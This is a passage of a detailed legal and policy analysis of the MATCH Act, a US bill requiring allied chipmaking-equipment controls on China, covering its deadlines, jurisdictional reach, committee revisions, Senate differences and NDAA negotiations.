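Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy agreed. They would have to certify that the extension was in the interest of national security, despite the risk that China would use the time to stockpile machines. They would also have to certify that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones, and tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling. Stockpiling could be difficult to prevent, because the new US rules would not yet apply to the foreign machines China would be buying.

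Under the bill, a country that shows progress gets only the extension. To avoid the US rules altogether, it must have put its controls into effect. Senator Andy Kim's office describes the deadline less strictly, writing that Commerce would act alone if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" within 150 days.

The waiver also fits poorly with the rest of the timetable. It can move the certification to day 240, but officials must still vouch on day 180 for controls that might not exist yet. Because the House waiver extends every 150-day deadline in the same subsection, a delay for the Dutch would apparently also delay the rules for American equipment. The Senate waiver extends only the certification deadline.

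A larger difference between the two texts is what happens if officials do nothing. The House text requires them to extend US rules unless they certify that all supplier countries have matched them. The Senate text that the U.S. Congress published requires a separate decision on each country. Before US rules could apply to Dutch machines, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with the Netherlands without success and that further delay would "materially undermine" US national security. An administration that preferred to keep talking could decline to make those findings, an option the House text does not give it. This is a difference in substance, though ChinaTalk treats the texts as differing mainly in tone.

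The House text has its own loophole. The extended rules on shipments apply to countries on the list that officials send to Congress. If officials sent neither a certification nor a list, they would have to extend the rules but would have no countries to apply them to.

### What counts as matching

A supplier country must have countrywide controls on all the covered equipment under its jurisdiction, and it must require licences for "all applicable items" under a policy of denial. For both requirements, the bill also accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect".

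The bill does not define that phrase, but it seems to let allies keep the legal form of their own export controls. Dutch rules, for example, require a licence for any destination and do not name China. If the Dutch government kept those rules and refused every application to sell an immersion scanner to a Chinese-owned plant, the effect on those sales would be the same as under an American countrywide control.

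The phrase also makes the test stricter than the one in the October 2023 rule on older immersion scanners, which was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* in August 2026. Rhodium Group says BIS wrote that rule to force the Netherlands to align. The rule's zero threshold doesn't apply to a country that has the scanners "specified on an export control list", so the Dutch licence requirement was enough for an exemption, regardless of which sales the Dutch government then approved. Under the bill, the Dutch government would have to refuse sales to ordinary Chinese chipmakers too.

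It is unclear how US officials would check this. Allied governments do not usually publish their decisions on individual licences, and the bill does not require them to share those decisions with Washington. The bill also does not say whether a single approved sale would count as a failure to match. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would have to decide, so one administration could accept an arrangement that another would reject.

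Companies would have little chance to challenge the result. The bill applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and from ordinary court review.

For the Netherlands and Japan, the condition on plants may be harder to meet than the one on machines. Neither country has a general control on exports of ordinary goods to restricted Chinese companies. To match US controls, each would need something like the US Entity List and would have to update it as SMIC or Huawei set up new subsidiaries. The bill also defines the goods by reference to American law, so a Dutch official might have to block the export of a Dutch pump to SMIC because the chip in its controller was made in a plant with American tools.

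Another gap is servicing, which the bill's definition of a countrywide control includes. The Dutch rules cover the parts, software and technology that an engineer uses, but not the work itself. The Dutch government could argue that withholding parts has the same practical effect, because a scanner eventually stops working without them. US officials might not accept that argument for a machine that could run for months on stored parts.

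The House text is inconsistent about what allies must restrict. Under its instructions for negotiations, US diplomats should ask allies to require licences for exports to covered facilities and servicing there. The certification test mentions neither the facilities nor servicing, so read literally, it would require an ally to restrict every applicable item, whoever was buying it. The drafters presumably meant to repeat the limit, and the Senate text limits this condition to exports to covered facilities.

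### How US rules would reach foreign machines

If a country did not match US controls, US officials could apply the countrywide ban to its machines by claiming jurisdiction over the machines, by restricting the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction, or both. For sales to covered facilities, however, the bill requires them to claim jurisdiction over the goods.

How far they could go depends on the term "applicable item", which takes in goods that BIS has the power to regulate but has so far left alone. The bill gives three examples:

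- **Foreign goods made with US technology.** A product qualifies if its maker used software or technology that is subject to the EAR. It also qualifies if it came from a plant, or from a major piece of equipment in a plant, that someone built with such technology.
- **Foreign goods with more than zero percent controlled US content.** One controlled American part is enough, where the usual threshold is 25 percent of the product's value.
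- **Foreign goods containing chips that officials presume someone designed or produced with US technology, software or equipment.** The chips themselves can be foreign, and the American contribution can be indirect.

The last of these covers almost any modern machine. A scanner or an etcher has chips in its controllers, sensors and power supplies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already presumes that every chip comes from a production line with at least one American tool. Under its rules, production includes testing and packaging as well as fabrication, so a chip made in a plant with no American equipment would still qualify if an American machine tested it. The bill goes further by including design, so a chip designed with American software would also qualify.

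Under the current rules, a single chip in a machine is enough to trigger the presumption. Rhodium Group calls one part of these rules the "single chip" standard but places the chip in the plant that built the machine. The regulation refers to a chip in the machine itself, which is easier to find. A company can try to rebut the presumption under these rules by tracing its chips. The bill uses the word "presumptively" but sets out no way to rebut the presumption, and a toolmaker would have to trace every chip in a machine through several suppliers.

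Simple spare parts might not be covered. A ceramic ring or a quartz window contains no chip, so it would be covered only if it had American content or if its maker used American technology or equipment. The US claim is therefore stronger for whole machines than for some of their spare parts.

The countrywide ban would apply only to allied chipmaking tools that are built with American technology and are also on the list of covered equipment, while the ban on sales to covered facilities covers goods of every kind. Neither ban matches the description in FDD Action's endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), which said that BIS would extend US jurisdiction over "all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology".

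Restricting components is a more modest legal claim, because the United States would be regulating its own exports rather than a Dutch or Japanese machine. The EAR already apply to American goods "wherever located", including an American part in a Japanese warehouse. The bill as introduced does not say which components are essential. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in committee in April, gives examples of components officials should consider as chokepoints, including deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and radio-frequency power generators.

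### An ASML scanner and a Tokyo Electron etcher

ASML now needs only a Dutch licence to ship an NXT:1980i to an ordinary Chinese plant that makes 28-nanometre chips. BIS's countrywide rule for foreign machines covers only more advanced scanners. Its wider rule covers the 1980i, but only for certain listed companies and, in the August 2026 version, for plants that make advanced logic or DRAM chips.

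If the Dutch government was still approving such sales on day 150, US officials would put the Netherlands on the list of countries that had not matched US controls. To claim jurisdiction over the scanner, BIS would have to add the 1980i to its countrywide rule and end the Dutch exemption for it. The chips inside the scanner would make it subject to the EAR. ASML would have to apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS would refuse. A Dutch licence would not help, because under the EAR, complying with a foreign export law does not excuse anyone from complying with US law.

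The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have less to do for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners. Its countrywide rule already makes those bound for China subject to the EAR, but BIS excludes shipments from the Netherlands from the licence requirement. It could remove that exclusion.

BIS could instead keep the 1980i out of China by forbidding Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, to supply a laser for any scanner going there, while still allowing lasers for scanners going to Taiwan. ASML might then try to use a laser from Gigaphoton in Japan, which could defeat the restriction unless BIS also claimed jurisdiction over the Japanese laser or restricted another American part.

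In *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the consultancy Capstone, Suri (2026) thinks it would be extremely challenging for ASML to design American technology out of its machines. Even if ASML replaced every American part in the machines, BIS could still claim jurisdiction because of the chips in them. ASML would need chips designed, made, tested and packaged without American technology, and BIS's presumption implies that these are very rare.

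Suppose Tokyo Electron wants to ship an etcher on the countrywide list from Japan to CXMT. BIS's wider rule would already cover many such etchers, because CXMT makes advanced DRAM, but Japan is exempt. If Japan failed to match US controls, BIS could remove the exemption and refuse a licence. CXMT's plants are covered facilities, so BIS would have to claim jurisdiction over the etcher even if it were an older type not on the list.

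BIS could also restrict the etcher's components. An etcher uses a radio-frequency generator to create its plasma and an electrostatic chuck to hold the wafer in place. If Tokyo Electron bought either part from an American supplier, BIS could forbid the company to use that part in machines for China. If it bought both from Japanese suppliers, this method would be much weaker and BIS would have to rely on the chips. ChinaTalk writes that all of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's tools depend on some American technology, but the component method requires a particular American part that the toolmaker cannot easily replace.

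After the sale, Tokyo Electron's engineers would also need a US licence to maintain the etcher at CXMT. This claim of US authority over servicing is newer than the one over machines. Rhodium Group noted that BIS can restrict the activities of US persons but has no such rule for foreigners, so it has used controls on goods to get a similar result. The bill would order BIS to require a licence for the work itself. BIS could enforce this most easily when the engineer needed a part or software update already subject to the EAR. It would be harder to enforce when a Chinese employee of Tokyo Electron adjusted a machine with tools already in the plant.

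Suri regards the bill as a large expansion of US practice because it would control whole categories of foreign equipment regardless of which chips the buyer makes, which earlier rules did not do. For example, the legal reasoning about the chips inside the 1980i dates from 2024, but BIS has not applied it to a Dutch machine going to an ordinary Chinese plant.

### Penalties

The introduced bill has no penalties of its own. BIS would presumably write the new controls into the EAR, in which case violations would fall under section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Baumgartner's April substitute would require BIS to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers and component suppliers, explaining the new rules and the penalties under section 1760.

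A court can punish a wilful violation with a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving that the violation was wilful. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If ASML sold a scanner for $50 million without a required licence, the civil penalty could reach $100 million.

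BIS can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from trading in goods subject to the EAR. For ASML this could be worse than a fine, since it would threaten the supply of American parts for all its scanners, including those for customers in Taiwan and the United States. Those customers cannot buy EUV scanners from anyone else, so they would be hurt too, and BIS might hesitate to do this. ChinaTalk adds that the United States could in theory seize a company's assets.

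Any enforcement case that had begun before the bill expired could continue.

### How the controls would end and return

If a country matched after the deadline, US officials could end or modify the controls on exports from that country once they had notified Congress, without waiting for other countries to match. But the House text says only that they "may" lift the controls, and the Senate text also leaves the decision to officials, so a government that changed its rules under pressure would have no guarantee of relief.

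Officials would have less discretion if the country later relaxed its rules. Once they determined that it had "materially weakened, suspended, or revoked" its controls, they would have 60 days to notify Congress and reimpose the US controls. In the House text, this also applies if the country weakens its policy of denying licences, which would cover a government that kept its published rules but quietly started approving sales again. However, the bill sets no deadline for the determination, so officials could delay it to put off a dispute with an ally. The House text also cites the wrong paragraph for the controls to be reimposed, apparently by mistake.

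Under both texts, the duty to reimpose controls applies only after officials have ended or modified US controls on a country, so it could cover a country that matched late but not one that matched on time. If Japan matched by day 150 and relaxed its rules a year later, the duty would not apply, because officials would never have imposed those controls. Officials would still have to certify in their annual report that every restricted export needed a US or allied licence under a policy of denial. They could not truthfully certify this unless Japan restored its controls or BIS imposed its own.

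## How the House committee narrowed the bill, and what Congress did next

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, less than three weeks after its introduction. It approved a substitute text by Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, which the House had printed on 20 April. Compared with the original, this version gives allied governments more time, leaves officials some room to grant licences, and covers fewer plants and tools. In June Baumgartner offered a further revision as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. By early December House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the MATCH Act in the NDAA, but they had not published the wording.

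### The committee vote

The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. Of the 21 other bills it considered that day, ten passed without a vote against, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Only two drew more opposition than the MATCH Act: one on exports related to synthetic biology (30 to 14), and one that would let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy propose export rules (25 to 19).

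Members also adopted, by voice vote, Baumgartner's amendment to his own substitute. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed another amendment but withdrew it. The summary describes neither amendment, so the approved text may differ in places from the substitute, which is the text compared below. But Baumgartner's June text keeps all the main changes, so his April amendment probably did not reverse any of them.

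The summary does not show who asked for the rewrite either. Two of the new clauses protect American toolmakers from losing sales to Dutch and Japanese rivals, which suggests that the companies' concerns had some influence. But Baumgartner may have added the clauses on his own initiative.

Several of the other bills would affect how BIS enforced the new controls. H.R. 5853 would raise the civil penalties for export violations, and H.R. 8202 would give the government ten years to bring a case. Both passed 44 to 0. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the session as the largest export-control markup in congressional history.

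### What changed

| | Introduced bill | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Waiver | Up to 90 more days | Up to 60 more days |
| Licence applications for exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no policy of denial stated in the controls |
| Plants under the plant ban | Advanced-chip plants; SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers; their affiliates and business partners | Advanced-chip plants; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if US rules already restrict them; Chinese toolmakers |
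| Tools named in the minimum list | Immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, through-silicon-via and cobalt tools | Immersion DUV scanners, through an export classification |
| Other tools in category 3B993 | Presumed covered | Covered only if they meet the general test |
| Controls on US companies alone | No clause | A clause against reading the bill as an order to impose them |

The committee did not change the definition of "applicable items". The United States would therefore claim authority over the same range of foreign goods, but the bill would require it to use that authority against fewer of them.

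### A longer deadline and a shorter waiver

The new deadline is 240 days, the most that the introduced bill allowed even with its full waiver. The new waiver could give allied governments 300 days. They would also have more time to impose controls after learning which machines and plants to cover. Officials would finish their review by day 90 instead of day 60, leaving about 150 days before the deadline, compared with 90 in the introduced bill.

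The delay also helps Chinese buyers. The rules for American equipment would not be due until day 240 either, so Chinese companies could spend eight months buying machines they expected to lose access to.

The committee version's limits make the waiver hard to use. The waiver can no longer postpone the rules for American equipment, only the certification that allies have matched US controls. If officials used it for the Netherlands, Lam and Applied Materials would face the new rules on day 240, while ASML might not face them until day 300. But another new clause forbids any waiver that would let allied controls be weaker in practice than American ones, or that would harm the technology leadership of US companies. A waiver would nearly always leave allied controls weaker while it lasted. Officials could argue that the clause covers only lasting differences, but its text contains no such limit.

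The committee's changes also made the timetable inconsistent. By day 180, officials must certify to Congress that every restricted export needs a US or allied licence. In the introduced bill, this deadline fell 30 days after the new rules were due, but in the committee version it falls 60 days before. Officials could not truthfully certify this unless BIS and every allied government acted early. The bill does not say what happens if they cannot.

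### Licences and servicing

The change from a policy of denial to a presumption of denial lets applicants argue for an exception. If ASML wanted to sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese plant that makes 28-nanometre chips, it could argue that the plant has never made advanced chips, has no link to SMIC and would accept inspections. BIS could still refuse, but the law would no longer require it to. The committee version does not define what would overcome the presumption, so the outcome would depend largely on the administration.

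The same change makes it easier for allies to match US controls. The Dutch government would need a presumption of denial, or controls with the same practical effect, so it could approve an occasional sale and still meet the requirement. The bill does not limit the number of such sales. However, US officials would have to monitor how allies apply their rules as well as the rules themselves, because the duty to reimpose US controls when an ally weakens its own now also covers weakening through "licensing administration policies or practices".

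The change is larger for servicing. The committee version defines a countrywide control on exports as a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, but a countrywide control on servicing as a licence requirement alone. It also no longer requires a policy of denial for servicing at restricted plants.

A passage on the annual report complicates this, because it requires officials to certify that servicing at restricted plants needs a licence and that they review applications "under the same standard". The drafters probably meant the presumption of denial that the previous item in the list sets for exports. On that reading, ASML would find it hard to get permission to repair a scanner at SMIC. The provisions set no standard for repairs at other Chinese plants, so BIS could approve those routinely.

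The committee version also suggests how BIS might regulate foreign engineers. It refers to General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to sell, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. The prohibition applies regardless of nationality, so it could cover a Dutch employee of ASML. Because it requires a violation, BIS could use it fairly easily for a scanner that a company had moved illegally to an advanced plant, but it would be harder to use for one that ASML had lawfully sold to SMIC years before.

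### Fewer plants

The committee version replaces "covered facility" with "key semiconductor manufacturing facility" and removes the broadest parts of the old definition. The facilities of a university with a Huawei research contract would no longer be restricted, nor would those of a German company that had bought a plant from SMIC. A joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker could no longer bring Samsung's Xi'an plant under the ban.

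The definition no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong. The ban would still cover any advanced-node chip plants they own in China, because it covers all such Chinese-owned plants, but it would not cover their other plants. Hua Hong could keep buying chemicals, pumps and many etching machines for its older production lines, although the countrywide control would still apply to immersion scanners. Huawei would remain on the Entity List, so suppliers would still need licences to sell to it, but BIS could change that without Congress.

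The narrower definition may reopen a gap that the sponsors wanted to close. Its first part covers a plant only if the plant is "engaged in the production" of advanced chips. A new plant that Huawei or a partner was still equipping would not have produced any, so it could arguably buy unlisted tools until production began. The introduced bill would have covered such a plant for its link to Huawei alone. The committee version also drops "developers" of chipmaking equipment, keeping only "producers" and "manufacturers", so it might miss a Chinese company still working on its first lithography machine.

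The bill still covers the advanced DRAM plants of CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, where coverage matters most. These plants are in China and Chinese-owned, so they meet the first part of the definition regardless of how the bill treats the company itself.

Whether its other facilities are covered depends on a second part, which starts from the three companies in section 5949 of the 2023 defence policy act, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and keeps those that US "end-user or end-use" controls restricted on 1 January 2026. SMIC and YMTC qualify because they are on the Entity List. The Select Committee's October 2025 report found that CXMT was not on the list, but an end-use control already required exporters to get a licence to supply its advanced production. The drafters probably meant to include CXMT, because the words "or end-use" would add little if they had meant only companies on the Entity List.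 They also cite a BIS rule of January 2025 on advanced chips as an example of the controls that count. A lawyer for CXMT could still object that an end-use control restricts a plant and not the company.

### Fewer tools, but every immersion scanner

The committee's change to 3B993, the category for tools that ordinary plants also use, is more important than the change to cryogenic etchers, which most reports have focused on. The introduced bill presumed the whole category was covered, while the committee version keeps only one entry, 3B993.f.1. The category's etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning machines would come under the countrywide control only if officials found that no country of concern made comparable tools in high volume.

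Removing through-silicon-via and cobalt tools from the minimum list has a smaller effect. The committee removed only the less capable versions. The more capable ones stay on the list because BIS already requires a licence to send them to any Chinese buyer. Removing cryogenic etchers has a larger effect, because BIS currently restricts them only for advanced plants. The bill would cover them only after a finding under the general test.

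The committee made other parts of the list firmer. The introduced bill let officials remove any item in classifications 3B001 and 3B002 that they decided did not belong. The committee version includes everything in both classifications as they stood on 1 January 2026. It also adds tools that an allied supplier country already controls under a presumption of denial. This may add few tools from the Netherlands, where officials say they judge each application on its merits.

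The immersion scanners remain in the bill because the committee version drops the overlay limits in entry 3B993.f.1. That entry covers scanners that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, have a minimum feature size of 45 nanometres or less, and have an overlay of more than 1.50 and at most 2.40 nanometres. The committee version includes equipment that meets the entry's parameters "excluding the parameters described in 3B993.f.1.b.2", which are the overlay limits, so only the wavelength and feature-size requirements apply.

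The formula for feature size shows which machines this covers:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 45 = 1.07

The committee version therefore covers a scanner using 193-nanometre light only if its numerical aperture is at least 1.07. Dry scanners cannot reach that, but immersion scanners with an aperture of 1.35 exceed it. An immersion scanner with an aperture below 1.07 would not be covered, but it would have little advantage over a dry one. In practice, the committee version covers every useful immersion scanner, including old machines with an overlay worse than 2.40 nanometres, which neither 3B001 nor the full 3B993 entry covers.

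The committee also changed the general test. Under the introduced bill, officials would have judged China's abilities as of the day of enactment. The committee version drops that date and requires them to repeat the review every year for five years. If a Chinese company learned to make a good etcher in large numbers in 2028, officials could take foreign etchers of that kind off the list, and their makers could compete for sales in China again. Officials could not remove immersion scanners or anything else on the minimum list this way.

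The review would also cover components, including light sources, optics and electrostatic chucks. If officials left a component off the list, they would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there. That would be hard to certify, which would push officials towards listing parts in doubtful cases.

### The clause against US-only controls

The most puzzling addition is a "rule of construction", a clause about how to read the rest of the law. It provides that nothing in the Act directs officials to enact "unilateral controls or licensing policies" where an allied supplier country's controls do not have the same practical effect as American ones. The clause seems clearly meant to prevent backfilling, in which, for example, Tokyo Electron sells an etcher after BIS stops Lam from selling one.

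But the clause conflicts with orders elsewhere in the bill. By day 240, BIS must publish rules for American equipment whether or not allies have matched them. If Japan's controls are still weaker then, the clause, read literally, means that the bill does not direct BIS to restrict American etchers. The bill might not direct BIS to extend US rules to Japanese etchers either, even though that order applies only to countries that have not matched. A single hold-out could therefore release officials from both duties and leave the deadline without force.

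A more sensible reading is that controls are "unilateral" only when they bind American companies and leave foreign competitors free. BIS would then satisfy the clause if it restricted American and Japanese etching machines together, even though Washington had acted alone. The clause would bar only controls that restricted American companies and let Japanese ones take their sales. This reading fits the courts' usual practice of avoiding interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

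Courts may never have to choose, however, because the bill keeps the existing limits on court review of export-control decisions. The administration would decide what the clause meant, and could cite it as a reason to do nothing if it wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch. But the clause limits only what the bill orders BIS to do, so an administration that wanted to act could still use BIS's own powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

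### The Senate bill

S. 4281, which went to the Senate Banking Committee on 13 April, is closer to the introduced House bill than to the committee version. The text published by the U.S. Congress keeps the 150-day deadline, the 90-day waiver and the policy of denial, including for servicing. It names Huawei and Hua Hong and covers affiliates and business partners. Its minimum list still includes all four kinds of tool.

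The Senate text is softer on allies than the House texts. It would require a separate finding against each country before US rules extend to that country's machines, and it declares that the best way to align controls is an agreement with "positive incentives" for those who join. Its rule on foreign servicing is also narrower. The House texts would require a US licence even for engineers from countries that had matched US controls, while the Senate text would require one only for equipment under the jurisdiction of a country that had not.

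The Senate bill also has a rule of construction, but that rule preserves the Commerce Department's existing powers to control exports. It does not discourage controls that apply only to American companies.

It also has its own drafting problem. To certify that a country has matched, officials must find that it has countrywide controls on "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment" under its jurisdiction. The word "covered" is missing, so a literal reading would require Japan to control even the simplest cleaning machine. The drafters almost certainly meant only the listed equipment, since the bill requires diplomats to seek controls on that equipment.

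The House and Senate texts therefore differ on nearly every point that the House committee changed. To reconcile them, Congress has to settle the deadline, the licensing standard, the lists of companies and tools, and whether officials must make a finding about each ally before acting.

### The defence-bill version

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, and AIP's tracker showed no further action on H.R. 8170 by June. Baumgartner instead offered his text as an amendment to the NDAA. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 16 June, keeps the 240-day deadline, the 60-day waiver, the presumption of denial, the clause against US-only controls and the April substitute's definition of restricted plants. Some of its differences from that substitute may come from the amendment that the committee adopted by voice vote.

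Most of the changes make the process easier for allied governments and for the administration:

- **Consultation.** Officials must consult partners and allies when they decide which machines and plants to list. In the April text they negotiated with allies over controls but drew up the list without them.
- **Confidentiality.** Officials may send Congress several documents in confidence, including the certification that all allies have matched, the waiver papers and the annual report. The congressional committees must then keep them from the public.
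- **The waiver.** The Commerce Secretary no longer needs the concurrence of the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The draft still defines the Secretary as acting "in coordination with" them, but coordination gives the other departments less power than a veto.
- **The minimum list.** It now consists only of 3B001, 3B002 and the immersion scanners in 3B993.f.1. The draft drops the general entry for tools, software and parts that already need a licence for any Chinese buyer.

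Confidentiality could help with the Dutch and Japanese governments, because a minister could agree to refuse certain sales without announcing a policy aimed at China. But outsiders could not then check whether an ally had matched US controls. The confidentiality clause does not mention the list of countries that have failed to match them, so a government on that list would have less protection from publicity than one that had complied.

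The June draft also changes the general test to compare Chinese tools with those that the United States and allied countries sell, rather than with the global market leader's. The change matters if a Chinese company becomes the market leader for some tool, because the April test would then compare that company's product with itself. The new wording does not specify which product to use when several allied companies sell competing machines of different quality.

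The June draft corrects two mistakes in the earlier House texts. To meet the certification test, allies now have to restrict exports of applicable items only when those exports go to listed plants, as the Senate text already provided. The requirement that officials explain why they omitted a component now cites the right list. The clause on reimposing controls still cites the wrong paragraph, and the certification on day 180 still comes before the rules are due.

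Proposing the amendment did not add it to the NDAA, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may vote on. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether that version contained the MATCH Act.

### The Senate and the December negotiations

In mid-July the Senate appeared ready to use the NDAA as well. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, cited reports of 14 July that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking such chips after export.

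The Senate then moved slowly, and the full chamber had apparently not passed its defence bill by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compared the two chambers' bills at that time, used the version passed by the full House but only a committee version from the Senate. The MATCH Act could still become law through the final NDAA, because negotiators from both chambers write that bill and can add measures that neither chamber has passed, usually with the agreement of the committees responsible for the subject.

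The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. Its chairman, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defence package. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, also backs the measures. Bloomberg expected the leaders to release the full package within days, according to Faisal.

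Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, the figure in the introduced House bill and in the Senate bill. Negotiators may have adopted the Senate's deadline, but news reports have often repeated the original figure after the House committee changed it. Tom's Hardware, for example, gave 150 days in an article that also mentioned the later removal of cryogenic etchers. The most recent published text, the June draft, sets the deadline at 240 days.

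Faisal's account of the servicing rules is closer to the House wording than to the Senate's. He writes that negotiators softened the rules so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. The House committee made that change in April, while the Senate bill still has a policy of denial. The final text may therefore combine parts of both bills, and could include changes found in neither.

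A measure can still fail after leaders agree on it. Faisal recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to strip a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's NDAA. The measure did not become law. But Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a provision that stays in the final text has a very good chance of becoming law. Both chambers must still approve the package, and the president must sign it or let it become law without a signature.

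### What happens next

If Congress adopts the June wording and the NDAA becomes law on 31 December 2026, the main deadlines are as follows.

| Days after enactment | Date | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 31 March 2027 | Finish the review of machines and plants |
| 120 | 30 April 2027 | Report to Congress on talks with allies |
| 180 | 29 June 2027 | Certify that restricted exports and servicing need licences |
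| 240 | 28 August 2027 | Publish rules for American equipment; certify that allies have matched, or list those that have not |
| 300 | 27 October 2027 | Certify or list, if the Secretary has used the waiver |

An earlier signature would bring every date forward by the same number of days. Under the Senate bill's 150-day deadline, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full waiver.

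The June draft, like the introduced bill, sets no date for extending US rules to Dutch and Japanese machines. ASML could therefore keep selling immersion scanners under Dutch licences for some time after 28 August.

If negotiators leave the MATCH Act out of the NDAA, or the NDAA fails, the bill will almost certainly lapse. H.R. 8170 and S. 4281 will expire if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress, choosing again between the stricter text of early April and the narrower ones that followed. The new bill would have to go through committee again, even though the committee approved the current one by 36 votes to 8. Until then, the existing American, Dutch and Japanese rules would continue to apply.

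## The case made by the bill's supporters

Supporters of the MATCH Act believe that the country with the most advanced chips will lead in AI, and that AI will shape military power. They argue that China cannot make those chips without American, Dutch and Japanese machines, but keeps buying them because Dutch and Japanese rules are looser than American ones. They say years of talks have not closed this gap, so Congress should set a deadline for allies to close it and apply US rules to foreign machines if allies miss it.

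Outside Congress, the bill's public backers are mostly researchers and advocacy groups. Baumgartner's office published endorsements from, among others, Saif Khan, a former technology director at the National Security Council, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, welcomed the committee vote in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports* (2026). No chipmaker or toolmaker appears on the sponsors' lists of endorsers, although the memory maker Micron worked on the bill behind the scenes.

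### Chips, AI and military power

The day before the House committee voted, the advocacy group FDD Action urged members to support the bill. Its alert, *Support Export Control Legislation at HFAC Markup* (2026), quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who had told the same committee in January that AI would determine who leads in "virtually all technologies, military and commercial". At an earlier briefing, which the group summarised in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026), two analysts argued that in AI "compute is power", meaning that progress depends on how much computing a country can use.

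Supporters base their military argument on the Chinese army's own plans. The army calls its doctrine "intelligentized warfare" and wants AI to help with sensing and battlefield decisions. In its October 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a count of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the army published in 2023 and 2024. The army is clearly buying AI, but the count does not show how many of those contracts need the most advanced chips.

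Supporters believe the United States has a large lead that it could still lose. US officials estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million in the United States, many of them several times as powerful as Huawei's. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output vary widely, and the committee cites one that put it at 800,000.

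China is further behind in high-bandwidth memory. The committee, also known as the House Select Committee on China, published a second report in April 2026. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that endorsed the bill, that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much of this memory as China in 2025. The institute expected the lead to shrink to about 70 times in 2026, which, if correct, gives supporters a good reason to act quickly.

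But China can get computing power without making chips. In the April report, the House Select Committee on China describes Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres in Malaysia and smuggling others into China. Since January 2026, BIS has also considered licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 of these chips, according to press reports, twice the number of chips US officials thought Huawei could make in a year. The MATCH Act addresses China's future ability to make its own chips and would do nothing about these other routes, so the committee recommends passing it together with bills on chip sales, cloud access and smuggling.

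The sponsors also worry that the United States depends on China for older chips. Baumgartner's office writes that Chinese-made legacy chips are now common in American weapons systems and critical infrastructure. This concern helps explain why the bill would restrict machines for plants that have nothing to do with AI.

### China's dependence on foreign machines

When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, the committee's chairman, Florida Republican Brian Mast, said, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips." That is too broad, because Chinese plants already own the machines to make older chips in huge numbers. McGuire's narrower claim, that China cannot make advanced chips without American and allied equipment, is easier to defend.

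The Select Committee cites China's purchases as evidence. Chinese customers paid the five largest toolmakers $38 billion in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee reasons that China wants to be self-sufficient and would buy Chinese machines if they were good enough. However, some of the purchases may have been stockpiling, and the total does not show which machines China could replace if it had to.

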